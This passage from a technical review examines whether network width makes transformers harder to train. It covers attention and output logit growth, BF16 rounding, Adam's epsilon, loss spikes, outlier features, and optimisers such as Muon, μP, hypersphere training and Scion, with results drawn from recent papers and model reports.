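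In the simplified model, the narrow network reaches the best solution available for the whole mixture. The apparent optimisation failure is therefore due to a shortage of capacity, which shows up as interference during training. Deep linear networks are still the clearest case of width helping only optimisation.

### How networks use extra feed-forward width

If extra width mainly supplied capacity for important new features, the activations of a wider layer should have high variance in more directions. Jha and Reagen (2025), in *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, tested this in LLaMA-style models with about 70, 130 and 250 million parameters. They kept the hidden dimension d fixed, varied the inner size of the feed-forward layers from d to 8d, and computed the variance of the inner activations in each direction.

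They summarised these variances with two measures. If pᵢ is the share of the total variance in direction i, the hard rank is 1/Σpᵢ², which mostly counts strong directions. The soft rank is the exponential of the entropy, −Σpᵢ log pᵢ, and gives more weight to weak ones. If one direction holds half the variance and 50 others share the rest equally, the hard rank is 3.9 and the soft rank is 14. With 100 weak directions instead of 50, the hard rank barely changes but the soft rank rises to 20.

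| Model | Growth in soft rank per doubling of inner size | Growth in hard rank per doubling of inner size |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 1.8 times | 1.4 times |
| 130 million | 2.1 times | 1.5 times |
| 250 million | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |

Widening the layers therefore added mostly directions with little variance. The hard-rank figures are noisy, and power laws explained only about a quarter of their variation in the smallest and largest models. Jha and Reagen conclude that feed-forward layers are often wider than necessary. But low-variance directions can still carry information that matters for rare inputs, and Huang and colleagues found that larger models gained most on those inputs.

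## Training failures in large transformers and how far width causes them

Training runs for the largest language models sometimes diverge after going well for weeks, and sometimes the loss jumps without warning. Width contributes to some of these failures, but researchers have reproduced most of them in small, narrow models. The failures look like evidence that big networks are hard to optimise because, in most of them, some quantity inside the network becomes too large.

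### Reproducing the failures in small models

Large training runs are too expensive to repeat for experiments, so in 2023 Wortsman and colleagues looked for the same failures in small transformers trained at high learning rates. Their models followed GPT-2's design, with fan-in scaling of the initial weights. They trained the models with AdamW for 100,000 steps on batches of about 131,000 tokens of web text. To make the models larger, they increased the width, depth and number of attention heads together.

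They measured the learning-rate sensitivity of each size, as defined at the start. Two failures known from large models, growth in the attention logits and growth in the output logits, also appeared in small models at high learning rates. The remedies engineers had used in large models worked in the small ones too.

The learning rate at which training diverged fell as the models grew, unless a remedy was applied to the attention logits. A model with 1.2 billion parameters and this remedy trained to a low loss at a learning rate of 0.3, whereas the peak rate for DeepSeek-V4-Flash was 0.00027, according to the *DeepSeek-V4* report. Even with the remedy, larger models were more sensitive to the learning rate.

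### Attention logits

An attention layer compares tokens with one another. In each attention head, one matrix turns a token's vector into a query and another turns it into a key. The attention logit for query qᵢ and key kⱼ is their dot product divided by a constant,

zᵢⱼ = ⟨qᵢ, kⱼ⟩ / √d_h,

where d_h is the length of a query, called the head dimension. A softmax then converts the logits into weights, which determine how much each token contributes to the output.

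Attention logits depend quadratically on the weights because the query and the key both scale with them. If the query and key matrices both triple, the logits grow ninefold, whereas tripling the weights of an ordinary layer only triples its output. Wortsman and colleagues suggest that this is why attention logits are the first values in a transformer to become too large. In their diverging runs, the queries and keys grew longer but did not point in more similar directions, which fits this explanation.

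Very large logits put nearly all of the softmax's weight on one token. With two tokens whose logits differ by 10, the weights are 0.99995 and 0.00005. The gradient passing back through the softmax is proportional to the product of these two weights, so it almost vanishes. The vanishing gradient can't be the whole problem, though, because Wortsman and colleagues saw the same instability when they replaced the softmax with a squared ReLU.

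A rough estimate shows how width could contribute to training failures by enlarging the attention logits. Each entry of a query or key is a sum of d products, where d is the width. If the input's entries have size 1 and are unrelated to the weights, which have typical size ρ, each sum has size ρ√d, so the logits are proportional to ρ²d. Under fan-in scaling, ρ² starts out proportional to 1/d, so the logits don't initially depend on width. But later in training, AdamW's learning rate and weight decay determine ρ regardless of width. At fixed settings, a model four times wider would then have logits about four times larger, or more if the weights have aligned with their inputs. In this estimate, lowering the learning rate in proportion to 1/d removes the growth.

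Query-key normalisation removes it more directly. Dehghani and colleagues introduced the method after attention logits grew out of control in an image transformer with 22 billion parameters. It applies a normalisation layer to each query and key before the dot product. Ignoring the layer's learned gains, each vector then has length √d_h, so no logit can exceed √d_h, or about 11 for a head dimension of 128. This limit does not depend on the width of the model or the size of the query and key matrices.

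### How large is too large

Wortsman and colleagues also tried to predict the failure. Every run whose largest attention logit exceeded 10,000 early in training diverged. They fitted a curve to the largest logit at each model size and used it to predict that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would exceed that level at a learning rate of 0.01. When they trained this model, it diverged, and its largest logit was close to the predicted value. In a separate test, they forced the logits of a 10-million-parameter model up to chosen levels. The loss began to rise at about 1,000, and at 10,000 it was higher than that of a model with no attention or feed-forward layers.

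Large logits don't always mean failure. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) measured attention logits of about 4,800 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a released model that works normally. Bias terms in the queries and keys produced these logits in a few dozen heads that act as attention sinks, which send most of their attention to a token with little relevant content. Further training barely changed the logits. Large logits that stay constant in a few heads seem to do much less harm than logits that keep growing.

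*Kimi K2* reports growing attention logits in a test model with 53 billion parameters, trained with the Muon optimiser. The largest logit soon passed 1,000. This happened more often with Muon than with AdamW. The team couldn't use query-key normalisation, because Kimi K2's form of attention saves memory by never building the full keys when the model is in use, so they developed QK-Clip instead.

After each update, QK-Clip checks the largest attention logit, S, in each head. If S exceeds a threshold τ, it shrinks the head's query and key weights so that their product is multiplied by τ/S. With τ = 100 and S = 400, the product falls to a quarter, so the query and key weights each halve. In Kimi K2, which used QK-Clip with τ = 100, the largest logit rose quickly to the threshold, stayed there for about 30% of training and then fell by itself. The loss had no spikes over 15.5 trillion tokens.

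Larger batches can also trigger the problem, even if the model is no wider. Developers usually raise the learning rate with batch size, and *MERIT* (2025) found that the largest attention logit in GPT models then rose far above its value in small-batch training.

### Separating width from depth

Wortsman and colleagues trained two further sets of models to find out which part of scaling raises the sensitivity. One set varied in width with six layers, and the other varied in depth with a width of 512. The researchers kept the head dimension constant by adding attention heads in proportion to width, and they normalised the queries and keys. Sensitivity rose with both width and depth, but faster with depth.

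This comparison is by number of parameters, which grows roughly as the square of the width but only in proportion to the depth. Multiplying the parameters by sixteen therefore takes four times the width or sixteen times the depth. So the result means that adding parameters through depth makes training more sensitive than adding them through width, but it doesn't show that doubling the depth is worse than doubling the width.

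When the experiment was repeated without query-key normalisation, attention logit growth became more common at larger sizes in both sets. This is probably the best evidence that width alone can make a transformer less stable. The effect is also specific, since normalising the query and key vectors in each head prevents it.

Part of the remaining rise with width may come from the measure. Sensitivity is an average over a fixed range of learning rates. If the best rate falls as a model widens, more of that range lies above it, and sensitivity rises even if the span of workable rates has not narrowed. Wortsman and colleagues recommend moving the range along with the best rate, but they thought their main models were too small to need this adjustment.

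Their experiments with μP partly test whether shifts in the best learning rate explain the rise in sensitivity. Dividing the learning rate of the linear layers by the increase in width kept the best rate nearly the same at every size, as the theory predicts, but it didn't lower the sensitivity or improve the loss. Shifts in the best rate therefore can't explain the whole rise. However, the models also grew deeper, and standard μP doesn't adjust for depth, so depth could explain the rest. Models trained with μP still needed query-key normalisation at high learning rates.

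At the largest size, the deep model reached a lower loss than the wide one despite being more sensitive, and a model scaled in both depth and width did best. Longer warmup reduced sensitivity, especially in the larger models, and so did keeping the strength of weight decay independent of the learning rate. Doubling or halving the number of training steps made little difference.

### Output logits and rounding error

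The output layer's logits can also drift. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the cross-entropy loss doesn't keep their overall level near zero. Wortsman and colleagues reproduced the resulting divergence in a model with only 2.4 million parameters, at a learning rate of 0.1. Its logits became very negative, and the loss rose towards the end of training. Without weight decay, this happened at every model size they tested.

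The usual remedy is z-loss, which Google researchers introduced while training the language model PaLM. If Z is the sum of the exponentials of the logits, z-loss adds 0.0001 × (log Z)² to the loss. If log Z starts at 0, lowering every logit by 100 adds 1 to the loss, which is a heavy penalty for a language model. In Wortsman and colleagues' experiments, z-loss prevented the divergence, and weight decay alone was enough to prevent it in the larger models.

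The drift in the average logit leaves the predictions unchanged, but *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) traces the harm it does to rounding. The paper first explains how the drift arises. The entries of the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits, p − y, always sum to zero, so plain gradient descent leaves the average logit where it was. Adam rescales each entry separately, which can move the average. If there are three possible tokens and the gradient is (−0.8, 0.5, 0.3), Adam's steps may be close to +1, −1 and −1 times the learning rate, and the average falls. These shifts accumulate over a long run.

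Most large models train in BF16, a 16-bit number format with about two to three significant decimal digits. Neighbouring numbers are 0.008 apart between 1 and 2, but a whole unit apart between 128 and 256. Logits of 200.3 and 200.8 therefore round to 200 and 201. The second token should be 1.6 times as likely as the first, but rounding makes it 2.7 times as likely. When the average logit drifts this far from zero, rounding distorts the small differences between logits that determine the predictions.

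To test this, Chen and colleagues trained models with 28 million parameters on 16 billion tokens, about 28 times the usual amount for that size, at a learning rate of 0.1. They changed only the precision of the output layer.

| Precision of the output layer | Output logits | Result |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 throughout | grew | diverged first |
| BF16 arithmetic, 32-bit stored weights | grew | diverged later |
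| 32-bit throughout | grew | stable with all five random seeds |

Rounding error grew by orders of magnitude before each failure. Three changes each kept the error small and prevented the failures: adding z-loss, subtracting the average row from the output matrix after every step, and training the output layer with SGD and momentum instead of AdamW. All three require much less computation than a 32-bit output layer, whose matrix multiplication is one of the largest in the model.

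The earlier finding that growing output logits are harmless under cross-entropy therefore holds only if the arithmetic is precise enough. Since output logits in the standard parametrisation can grow with width, a wider model might reach the coarse part of the BF16 range sooner. This is an inference, because the experiment varied precision at only one small model size. In these models, the failure depended on a high learning rate and very long training. Chen and colleagues caution that spikes in larger models at normal learning rates may have other causes.

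### Gradients that shrink below Adam's epsilon

The constant ε in Adam's divisor, usually 10⁻⁸, has almost no effect while gradients are much larger than it. If a layer's typical gradient is also 10⁻⁸, its updates are half their normal size. If the gradient is 10⁻⁹, the updates are only 9% of normal, and the layer almost stops learning.

Wortsman and colleagues found that gradients shrank as models grew and as the learning rate rose. In a model with 4.8 billion parameters and a learning rate of 0.3, they fell to about the size of ε, the small constant in the denominator of AdamW's update. Lowering ε to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss and kept the gradients from collapsing, while raising it to 10⁻⁶ made training diverge.

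They attribute the shrinking gradients mainly to the final normalisation layer. Each token's vector grows with depth because of the residual connections, and with the learning rate because higher learning rates produce larger weights. The final normalisation layer scales the vector back down, which also divides the gradient by the vector's size. Activations early in the network were roughly the same size in small and large models, which suggests that depth and the learning rate contribute more than width.

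Width also has a separate effect, which is to shrink the gradient for each weight because there are more units. In the standard parametrisation, the gradient vector passed back to a hidden layer keeps about the same length as the layer widens, so each of its n entries shrinks as 1/√n. The gradient for a single weight shrinks by the same factor, so it is four times smaller in a network sixteen times wider. This can slow training, but lowering ε, a constant in AdamW, fixes it. The *DeepSeek-V4* models used an ε of 10⁻²⁰ for the parameters that AdamW trained.

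### Loss spikes

A loss spike is a sudden jump in the loss, which may recover within a few steps or never. One cause is that Adam estimates the typical gradient size from a running average of squared gradients, which can lag behind the real gradients. The setting β₂ controls how quickly this average responds to new gradients. If gradients vanish, the average takes about 690 steps to halve when β₂ is 0.999, but only about 14 when it is 0.95.

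If the gradients for some weights have been steady and suddenly become ten times larger, Adam's steps ten updates later are almost five times their normal size with β₂ at 0.999 and the usual momentum of 0.9. This is because Adam's running average of squared gradients has hardly responded. With β₂ at 0.95, the steps are about 8% larger than normal. Large steps taken when the curvature is high can push the loss up sharply.

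*Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) observed this process in a transformer with 10 million parameters. Before each of seven spikes, the average of squared gradients for the affected weights decayed at almost exactly the rate set by β₂, because new gradients were adding almost nothing to it. Adam's steps for those weights therefore kept growing relative to the gradient. The average then jumped as the spike began. Lowering β₂ reduced the number of spikes in this model and in one with 187 million parameters trained on 100 billion tokens.

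*Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) describes spikes from which a chemistry model's training didn't recover. A much lower learning rate prevented them but slowed training and gave a higher final loss. Moving the normalisation layers to the start of each block and lowering β₂ also prevented the spikes, so the difficulty came partly from the network's design and the optimiser's settings.

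β₂ can't be the only cause. Chen and colleagues saw fast spikes with β₂ at 0.95 in a model with 162 million parameters whose normalisation layers had no learned gains. Adding the gains greatly reduced the spikes in all five pairs of runs they compared. Skipping the batch of data that set off a spike only delayed the next one, so the data alone weren't to blame either.

The frequency of loss spikes also varies during a run. The *K2-V2* report (2025) counted spikes by comparing each loss with the median of recent losses, and found that the vast majority fell in the first 40% of training. One cluster was bad enough that the team restarted from an earlier checkpoint. Width stays constant during a run, so it can't explain this timing by itself, though it could still make a network more prone to spikes when other conditions favour them.

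### Outlier features

Trained transformers often have a few hidden units whose activations are far larger than the rest. These outlier features make low-precision arithmetic less accurate, because a number format that covers the largest values represents ordinary ones less precisely.

*Quantizable Transformers* (2023) links extreme activations to attention heads that have nothing useful to add for a particular token. A softmax can never give a weight of exactly zero, so a head can only approach zero by making its logits very different from one another. The preceding feed-forward layer learns to produce extreme activations that create those differences. The paper proposes stretching the softmax's output slightly and clipping it at 0 and 1. If the range 0 to 1 is stretched to −0.03 to 1, any weight below about 0.029 becomes exactly zero, and the extreme logits are no longer necessary.

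In stress tests for *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), outliers also grew almost in proportion to the learning rate, and the frequency of spikes grew much faster. The Qwen team interprets this to mean that a network trained at a high learning rate needs some way to rescale its activations. Outliers can do this, but they leave training fragile. Multiplying the activations by a learned gate rescales them more safely.

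Several recent models include such a gate or a cap. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 688-billion-parameter model with query-key normalisation and a gate after each normalisation layer. The gate slowed training by about 5%, but the run was stable enough for the team to drop an extra set of normalisation layers that the previous model had needed. Kimi K3 uses an activation function that smoothly limits large values inside its feed-forward layers.

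*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) compared a function of this kind with the uncapped version in two otherwise identical models with 393 million parameters. On most tests, their scores differed by no more than about 1.5 points, but on a test of finding a fact in a long text, the capped model scored 69.6% and the uncapped model 87.8%. Each model was trained only once, so the gap may be due to chance, but it suggests that some large activations could be useful.

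### What the largest runs report

Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro have the same width and number of layers, and both teams trained most of the weights with Muon. If width were the main cause of instability, the two models should have similar trouble.

| | Kimi K2 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden dimension | 7,168 | 7,168 |
| Layers | 61 | 61 |
| Total parameters | 1.04 trillion | 1.6 trillion |
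| Inner size of each expert | 2,048 | 3,072 |
| Training tokens | 15.5 trillion | 33 trillion |
| Control of attention logits | QK-Clip | normalised queries and keys |
| Loss spikes | none | repeated in the V4 series |

The DeepSeek team blamed extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers and the routing of tokens to experts. Returning to an earlier checkpoint helped only for a while. The team had more lasting success choosing each token's experts using weights from some steps earlier, which breaks the loop between routing and the rest of the network. This adds about 20% to the training time while active, so the system turns it on only after a spike. The team also clamped values inside the feed-forward layers, limiting one part to between −10 and 10 and capping the other at 10. They say they don't yet fully understand why the two remedies work.

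The comparison shows that a run can be stable at a width of 7,168. It can't show that width has no effect, because the two runs also differ in their data, length, attention design and experts. Nearly all reports from large runs have the same problem, because teams change width, depth, data, batch size and numerical precision together and usually train each large model only once. A team that sees new failures in its largest model therefore can't tell from that run alone whether width caused them.

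Bugs also make it harder to tell why large models fail to train. Beren, a researcher who blogs about training language models, warns that some bugs barely affect small models but cause major failures in large ones. Beren also notes that developers now often limit depth. The newer models tabulated at the start all have fewer layers than the 126 in Llama 3's 405-billion-parameter model. If sensitivity rises faster when parameters are added through depth, as it did in Wortsman and colleagues' small models, limiting depth may have made the newer models easier to train.

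## What happens when the size of weights and updates is fixed across widths

Large training runs differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of width. Optimisers that keep the size of weights or updates constant allow a more direct test. If growing singular values make wide networks hard to train, preventing that growth should remove the difficulty. Most experiments with these optimisers measure learning-rate transfer across widths.

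### How Muon sets the size of an update

Muon rescales a whole matrix at once, whereas Adam rescales each entry separately. As Magakyan, Parrilo and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon*, describe it, each step involves four operations:

1. Multiply the previous momentum matrix by a constant below 1 and add the new gradient.
2. Divide the result by its Frobenius norm, so that all its singular values lie between 0 and 1.
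3. Push the singular values towards 1 without changing the singular directions, which is called orthogonalisation.
4. Multiply by the learning rate and subtract the result from the weights.

Computing the singular values directly would be slow, so the third operation uses matrix multiplication instead. A common version replaces the matrix X with 2X − 1.5(XXᵀ)X + 0.5(XXᵀ)²X five times. Each replacement turns a singular value x into 2x − 1.5x³ + 0.5x⁵. A singular value of 0.1 becomes 0.20, 0.39, 0.69, 0.97 and finally 1.00. A singular value of 0.003 only reaches about 0.1, because the polynomial roughly doubles very small numbers.

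In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) also multiply the updates to non-square matrices by √(fan-out/fan-in), as in the spectral condition. With a learning rate of η, an update to a square matrix has a spectral norm of about η at any width n, and its typical entry is about η/√n. Muon spreads its update over every direction, so the entries can be larger than the 1/n allowed for a rank-one Adam update.

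### Muon's momentum in larger models

Five rounds of the polynomial are enough only if most singular values start well above 0.003. To see how these values change with model size, Magakyan and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models with 77 million to 2.8 billion parameters and widths of 512 to 2,560. They trained each model on the number of tokens that earlier scaling laws recommend for its size. Soon after training began, the singular values of the normalised momentum settled at levels that depended on the layer and model size.

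In most layers, the momentum's singular values, divided by its Frobenius norm, fell as about M^(−0.25), where M is the number of parameters. That is a roughly 2.5-fold drop from the smallest model to the largest. Width alone explains most of this. If the singular values of an n × n matrix keep the same relative sizes as n grows, dividing by the Frobenius norm makes a typical one fall as 1/√n, or 2.2-fold over this range. But in some late layers they fell as fast as M^(−0.96), or about 32-fold, so the momentum became concentrated in a smaller share of directions.

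At larger sizes, five rounds would leave many directions in those layers with singular values far below 1. This could slow learning, but it wouldn't bring back growth in the spectral norm, because the largest singular value would still be near 1. When Magakyan and colleagues orthogonalised only the strongest half of the directions and dropped the rest, training was nearly as good as with full Muon. Keeping only the top quarter required about 10–20% more data, and keeping only the top tenth made training about 50% less efficient. DeepSeek-V4 uses ten rounds, which orthogonalise weak directions more accurately.

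### Which measure of size matters

Spectral normalisation changes an update less than Muon does. It divides the update by its spectral norm and multiplies it by η√(fan-out/fan-in), which preserves the relative sizes of its singular values. Qiu and colleagues estimate the norm by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose until the vector aligns with the top singular direction. This takes only two matrix-vector multiplications per layer at each step.

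Other methods fix the typical entry size or the Frobenius norm. Whether this also controls the spectral norm depends on how the update's singular values are distributed. The table compares a flat update, whose singular values are all equal, with a rank-one update.

| What the method fixes in an n × n update | Spectral norm if flat | Spectral norm if rank one |
|---|---|---|
| Typical entry at η | η√n | ηn |
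| Typical entry at η/n | η/√n | η |
| Frobenius norm at η√n | η | η√n |
| Spectral norm at η | η | η |

Qiu and colleagues tested several optimisers on transformers with widths from 128 to 4,096, trained on 100 million tokens of web text. For every optimiser, the best learning rate was more stable across widths under μP than when the same rates were used at every width. With Muon, both schemes give the hidden matrices identical rates, so the improvement must have come from the embedding and output layers. Fixing the size of updates to the hidden matrices is therefore not enough to keep the best learning rate stable if those other layers are scaled wrongly.

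Several optimisers still had problems under μP. With SOAP, which also rescales whole matrices, the best learning rate was unstable, and the effect of each update on the network's features depended on width even early in training. With AdaMuon and two versions of Shampoo, the best learning rate rose relative to the μP rule as the network widened. These optimisers make the singular values of an update more equal and then fix the size of its entries, so their updates follow the second row of the table. Qiu and colleagues traced the rise to the stable rank of the updates, which didn't depend on width early in training but later grew with it, so updates in the wide networks ended up with spectral norms that were too small.

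This measurement was missing from the debate about alignment. But it covers optimisers designed to strengthen weak directions, so the stable rank of Adam's updates may behave differently.

Spectral normalisation kept the best learning rates at least as stable across widths as μP did, and it made changes in the network's features more consistent late in training. Because spectral normalisation only alters the overall size of each update, these results are good evidence that the spectral norm of the updates affects whether a learning rate transfers. Splitting each matrix into blocks of a fixed size and rescaling each block separately also made the best learning rates stable for SOAP and both versions of Shampoo.

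The results were similar in longer runs, with 20 tokens per parameter and widths from 256 to 2,048. Under μP, the best learning rate was similar at the smallest and largest widths, but without adjustment for width, it fell substantially as width increased. Spectral normalisation gave slightly lower losses than μP and made training less sensitive to the learning rate. Qiu and colleagues still recommend checking whether μP needs a correction when width varies more than tenfold, since Everett and colleagues had found that μP's learning rates can be too high for large models.

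### Fixing the weights but not the updates

The normalised transformer, or nGPT, is a more direct test of the effect of weight size. At each training step, it rescales every weight vector to length 1, and it also normalises the vectors that pass between layers. Learned multipliers set the network's scales. nGPT needs neither weight decay nor warmup. If weight growth were the reason wide networks need smaller learning rates, nGPT's best learning rate should be the same at every width.

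*Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (Shigida, Hanin and Gromov, 2026) reports that the best learning rate for nGPT, a normalized transformer, drifted as width changed in 12-layer models trained on about 21 billion tokens. In νGPT, the paper's modified version, the hidden layers' learning rate scales with width n as n^(−0.75), and the same base rate worked best at every width. A network sixteen times wider therefore uses a hidden-layer learning rate eight times smaller, compared with sixteen times smaller under μP.

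The exponent is midway between those of the 1/n rule for full alignment and the 1/√n rule for no alignment. Shigida and colleagues chose it because they measured partial alignment in nGPT, and it transferred somewhat better than the μP rule.

Fixing the size of the weights doesn't make the best learning rate independent of width, because the effect of each update can still grow with width. But νGPT's best loss was about the same as a tuned nGPT's or slightly better. This suggests that the drift in the best learning rate made tuning harder, but didn't make wide networks harder to train at a good learning rate.

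### Fixing both weights and updates

Hypersphere optimisation fixes the Frobenius norm of each weight matrix, which places the matrix on a sphere in the space of all possible weights. MuonH, a version developed by Wen and colleagues, combines this with Muon. It scales Muon's update to the same norm as the weights, multiplies it by η and subtracts it. It then rescales the new matrix to its original norm:

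W ← c(W − ηU)/‖W − ηU‖,

where c is the initial Frobenius norm, U is the scaled update and the norm in the denominator is also the Frobenius norm. Weight decay has almost no effect here, because the rescaling reverses it.

*Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* explains why this method needs no 1/n rule. A square matrix with initial entries of size 1/√n has a Frobenius norm of √n, so each update has a Frobenius norm of η√n. If the update's n singular values are all equal, each is η, so the update's spectral norm stays constant as the network widens at a fixed learning rate.

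This argument depends on Muon, because a rank-one update with the same Frobenius norm would have a spectral norm of η√n. It also assumes that the weights have fairly equal singular values, which isn't true of matrices trained with AdamW. If the law Fan and colleagues measured held on the sphere, the largest singular value of the weights would grow as n^0.25 and double when the network became sixteen times wider. Muon may produce weights with more equal singular values, in which case the growth would be slower.

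The experiments covered dense models with 208 million to 3.8 billion parameters. Without an adjustment for depth, the best learning rate fell from 0.016 in the 8-layer model to 0.008 in the 24-layer model. With an adjustment that depended only on depth, it stayed between 0.014 and 0.016. Because the width was always 128 times the depth, a learning rate that falls as 1/√depth also falls as 1/√width, so these results don't show whether width needed a correction of its own.

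Scion, a method from Pethick and colleagues, fixes the size of updates and limits the weights in a different way. It chooses a norm for each layer and a maximum size ρ. At each step, it finds the matrix D within that limit that would lower the loss most if the loss were linear, and then takes a weighted average:

W ← (1 − γ)W + γD.

Here γ, which lies between 0 and 1, acts as the learning rate. If the norm is the spectral norm, D points in the same direction as Muon's update. An average of two matrices whose norms are at most ρ also has a norm of at most ρ, so the norm of the weights never exceeds ρ, however long training lasts. The factor 1 − γ is a form of weight decay.

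*Learning Rate Transfer and Feature Learning Across Depth for Constrained Spectral Optimizers* (Pot, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2026) proves that Scion's best learning rate doesn't depend on hidden width. The paper's version, Complete Scion, also divides the output of each residual block by a power of the depth. In tests on a small GPT model trained on web text and on two kinds of image classifier, learning rates tuned on small models transferred to wider and deeper ones. Of these methods, Scion comes closest to removing eigenvalue growth, and these results support the idea that wide networks don't need smaller learning rates once their weights and updates have the right size.

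### A method that transfers without a spectral limit

A result from Xu, Li and Lu (2026), in *On the Width Scaling of Neural Optimizers Under Matrix Operator Norms I*, fits this account less neatly. They studied optimisers that normalise each row or column of the gradient separately, which takes less computation than Muon because it doesn't require multiplying matrices together. Row normalisation raises the absolute value of each gradient entry to the power p − 1, keeps its sign and rescales the row. The optimiser then multiplies each row by n^(−1/p). When p = 1, the update is the sign of each entry multiplied by 1/n, which is essentially Adam under μP.

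With p = 3, the method allows updates whose spectral norm grows with width. Xu and colleagues give the example of a matrix whose first column has entries of size n^(−1/3) and whose other entries are zero. It stays within the method's limit, but its spectral norm is √n × n^(−1/3) = n^(1/6). Even so, the best learning rate with p = 3 stayed the same from GPT-2 Small to GPT-XL, so the learning rate can transfer without a guaranteed limit on the updates' spectral norm.

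However, the experiment is a weak test of what happens when spectral norms grow. If the two models have GPT-2's usual widths of 768 and 1,600, n^(1/6) rises by only 13% between them. The matrix is also a constructed example. If the gradient comes from a single example whose inputs are Gaussian, row normalisation with p = 3 gives a spectral norm of about 1.27 at every width. The norm grows only if one unit dominates the input. Outlier features could bring real updates closer to this case, so measuring the updates' spectral norms in the trained models would be more informative.

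Xu and colleagues also show that a constant spectral norm doesn't guarantee constant curvature. For an optimiser like Muon, their upper limit on curvature grows as √n, because the spectral norm limits the total length of a change in a layer's output but not how the change is divided between units. Suppose n = 1,024 and the length is limited to √n, which is 32. The squared changes have a root mean square of 1 if every unit changes by 1, but 32 if only one unit changes, by 32. These squares appear in the second derivatives of the loss, so curvature can be much higher when the change is concentrated in a few units.

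This is a worst case, and row normalisation and Adam with the 1/n rule both avoid it by limiting the change in each unit. Xu and colleagues suggest that it may also explain a disagreement about Muon's learning rate. Some large implementations tie Muon's rate to Adam's in a way that makes it fall as 1/√n. Xu and colleagues propose that a rate that stays constant across widths suits the start of training, while one that falls with width suits the later stages. Qiu and colleagues consider the implementations' rule incorrect, and Muon's success in their width experiments is evidence against needing a smaller rate, at least in short runs.

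### Whether wide networks gain more from spectral updates

Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2025), in *When do spectral gradient updates help in deep learning?*, argue that Muon-style updates should help more as networks get larger. They compare how much one step of each method is guaranteed to lower the loss, using a safe step size. Let G be the gradient for a weight matrix and A the matrix of activations that enters the layer. For a spectral update, the guarantee is larger than for plain gradient descent by a factor of about

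(nuclear rank of G) / (stable rank of A).

The nuclear rank is the square of the sum of G's singular values, divided by the sum of their squares. It is 4 for singular values of 1, 1, 1 and 1, but about 1.6 for 10, 1, 1 and 1. A high nuclear rank means useful changes are spread over many directions. Plain gradient descent moves mostly along the few directions with the largest singular values, whereas a spectral update moves equally far along every direction.

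A low stable rank for the activation matrix A means the inputs lie mostly along a few directions. These directions have high curvature, so gradient descent has to take small steps in every direction. If the gradient has a nuclear rank of 100 and the activations have a stable rank of 5, the guarantee for the spectral update is about 20 times larger than for gradient descent.

Davis and Drusvyatskiy prove that, in several kinds of network, activations at random initialisation have a low stable rank that doesn't grow with width. In a simplified model with fixed random features, they also prove that the gradient's nuclear rank soon becomes proportional to the dimension of the data and stays that high for many steps. The predicted advantage of spectral updates therefore grows in proportion to that dimension. A small GPT model met both conditions for this advantage, since its activations kept a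 low stable rank throughout training and its gradients kept a high nuclear rank.

The theory compares single steps of spectral and plain gradient descent, but language models are normally trained with Adam. The measured gain over AdamW didn't clearly grow with model size. Qiu and colleagues trained models with 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters and found that, at every size, AdamW needed about 1.4 times as much computation as Muon, Shampoo or SOAP to reach a given loss. They didn't count the optimisers' own computation, which is usually small.

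The gain also depended on how Muon's learning rate and weight decay scaled with width. When both were held constant, the gain shrank quickly as the models grew. When both fell as 1/width, which suits AdamW, the gain was below 1.1 times at 1.4 billion parameters. Muon's updates don't grow with width, so the 1/width rule makes them needlessly small. Here a smaller learning rate did make training less efficient.

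### Transfer, speed and stability

A stable best learning rate saves tuning, but it doesn't show that wide networks train faster. In the hypersphere experiments, models with and without the depth adjustment reached similar losses when each used its own best rate. The benefit appeared when the researchers tuned only the smallest model and copied its settings to larger ones. At the largest size, the Muon baseline needed 1.58 times as much computation as hypersphere training with the full set of scaling rules to reach the same loss, according to fitted curves. Without those rules, hypersphere training needed more computation than the baseline.

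Fixed norms also don't prevent every kind of instability. Under hypersphere training, none of six warning signs, such as large logits and outlier activations, got worse with size in mixture-of-experts models with up to 13.3 billion parameters. But this depended partly on a change to how the model weights its experts' outputs. Without that change, a measure of the size of the logits that assign tokens to experts rose from about 25 to over 190. In the largest dense models, the size of the feed-forward outputs spiked after about 110 billion tokens with two of the three attention designs.

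Fixing the Frobenius norm of the weights gives wide networks only weak theoretical protection against growing outputs. If an n × n matrix has a Frobenius norm of √n, its typical outputs can still be up to √n times as large as its typical inputs, which is 55 times at a width of 3,072. Muon alone offers even less protection, because it fixes the size of each update but not the size of their sum. A thousand updates, each with a spectral norm of 0.01, can add up to a matrix with a spectral norm of 10 if they all point the same way. This is probably why Kimi K2, which was trained with Muon, also needed query-key clipping.

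These tests differ from current models most in the length of training. Qiu and colleagues' widest networks were more than half as wide as Kimi K3 but were trained on only 100 million tokens. The 3.8-billion-parameter hypersphere model was trained on about 190 billion tokens, whereas DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion. Drifts in weights or logits that take trillions of tokens to cause trouble wouldn't show up in any of these experiments.
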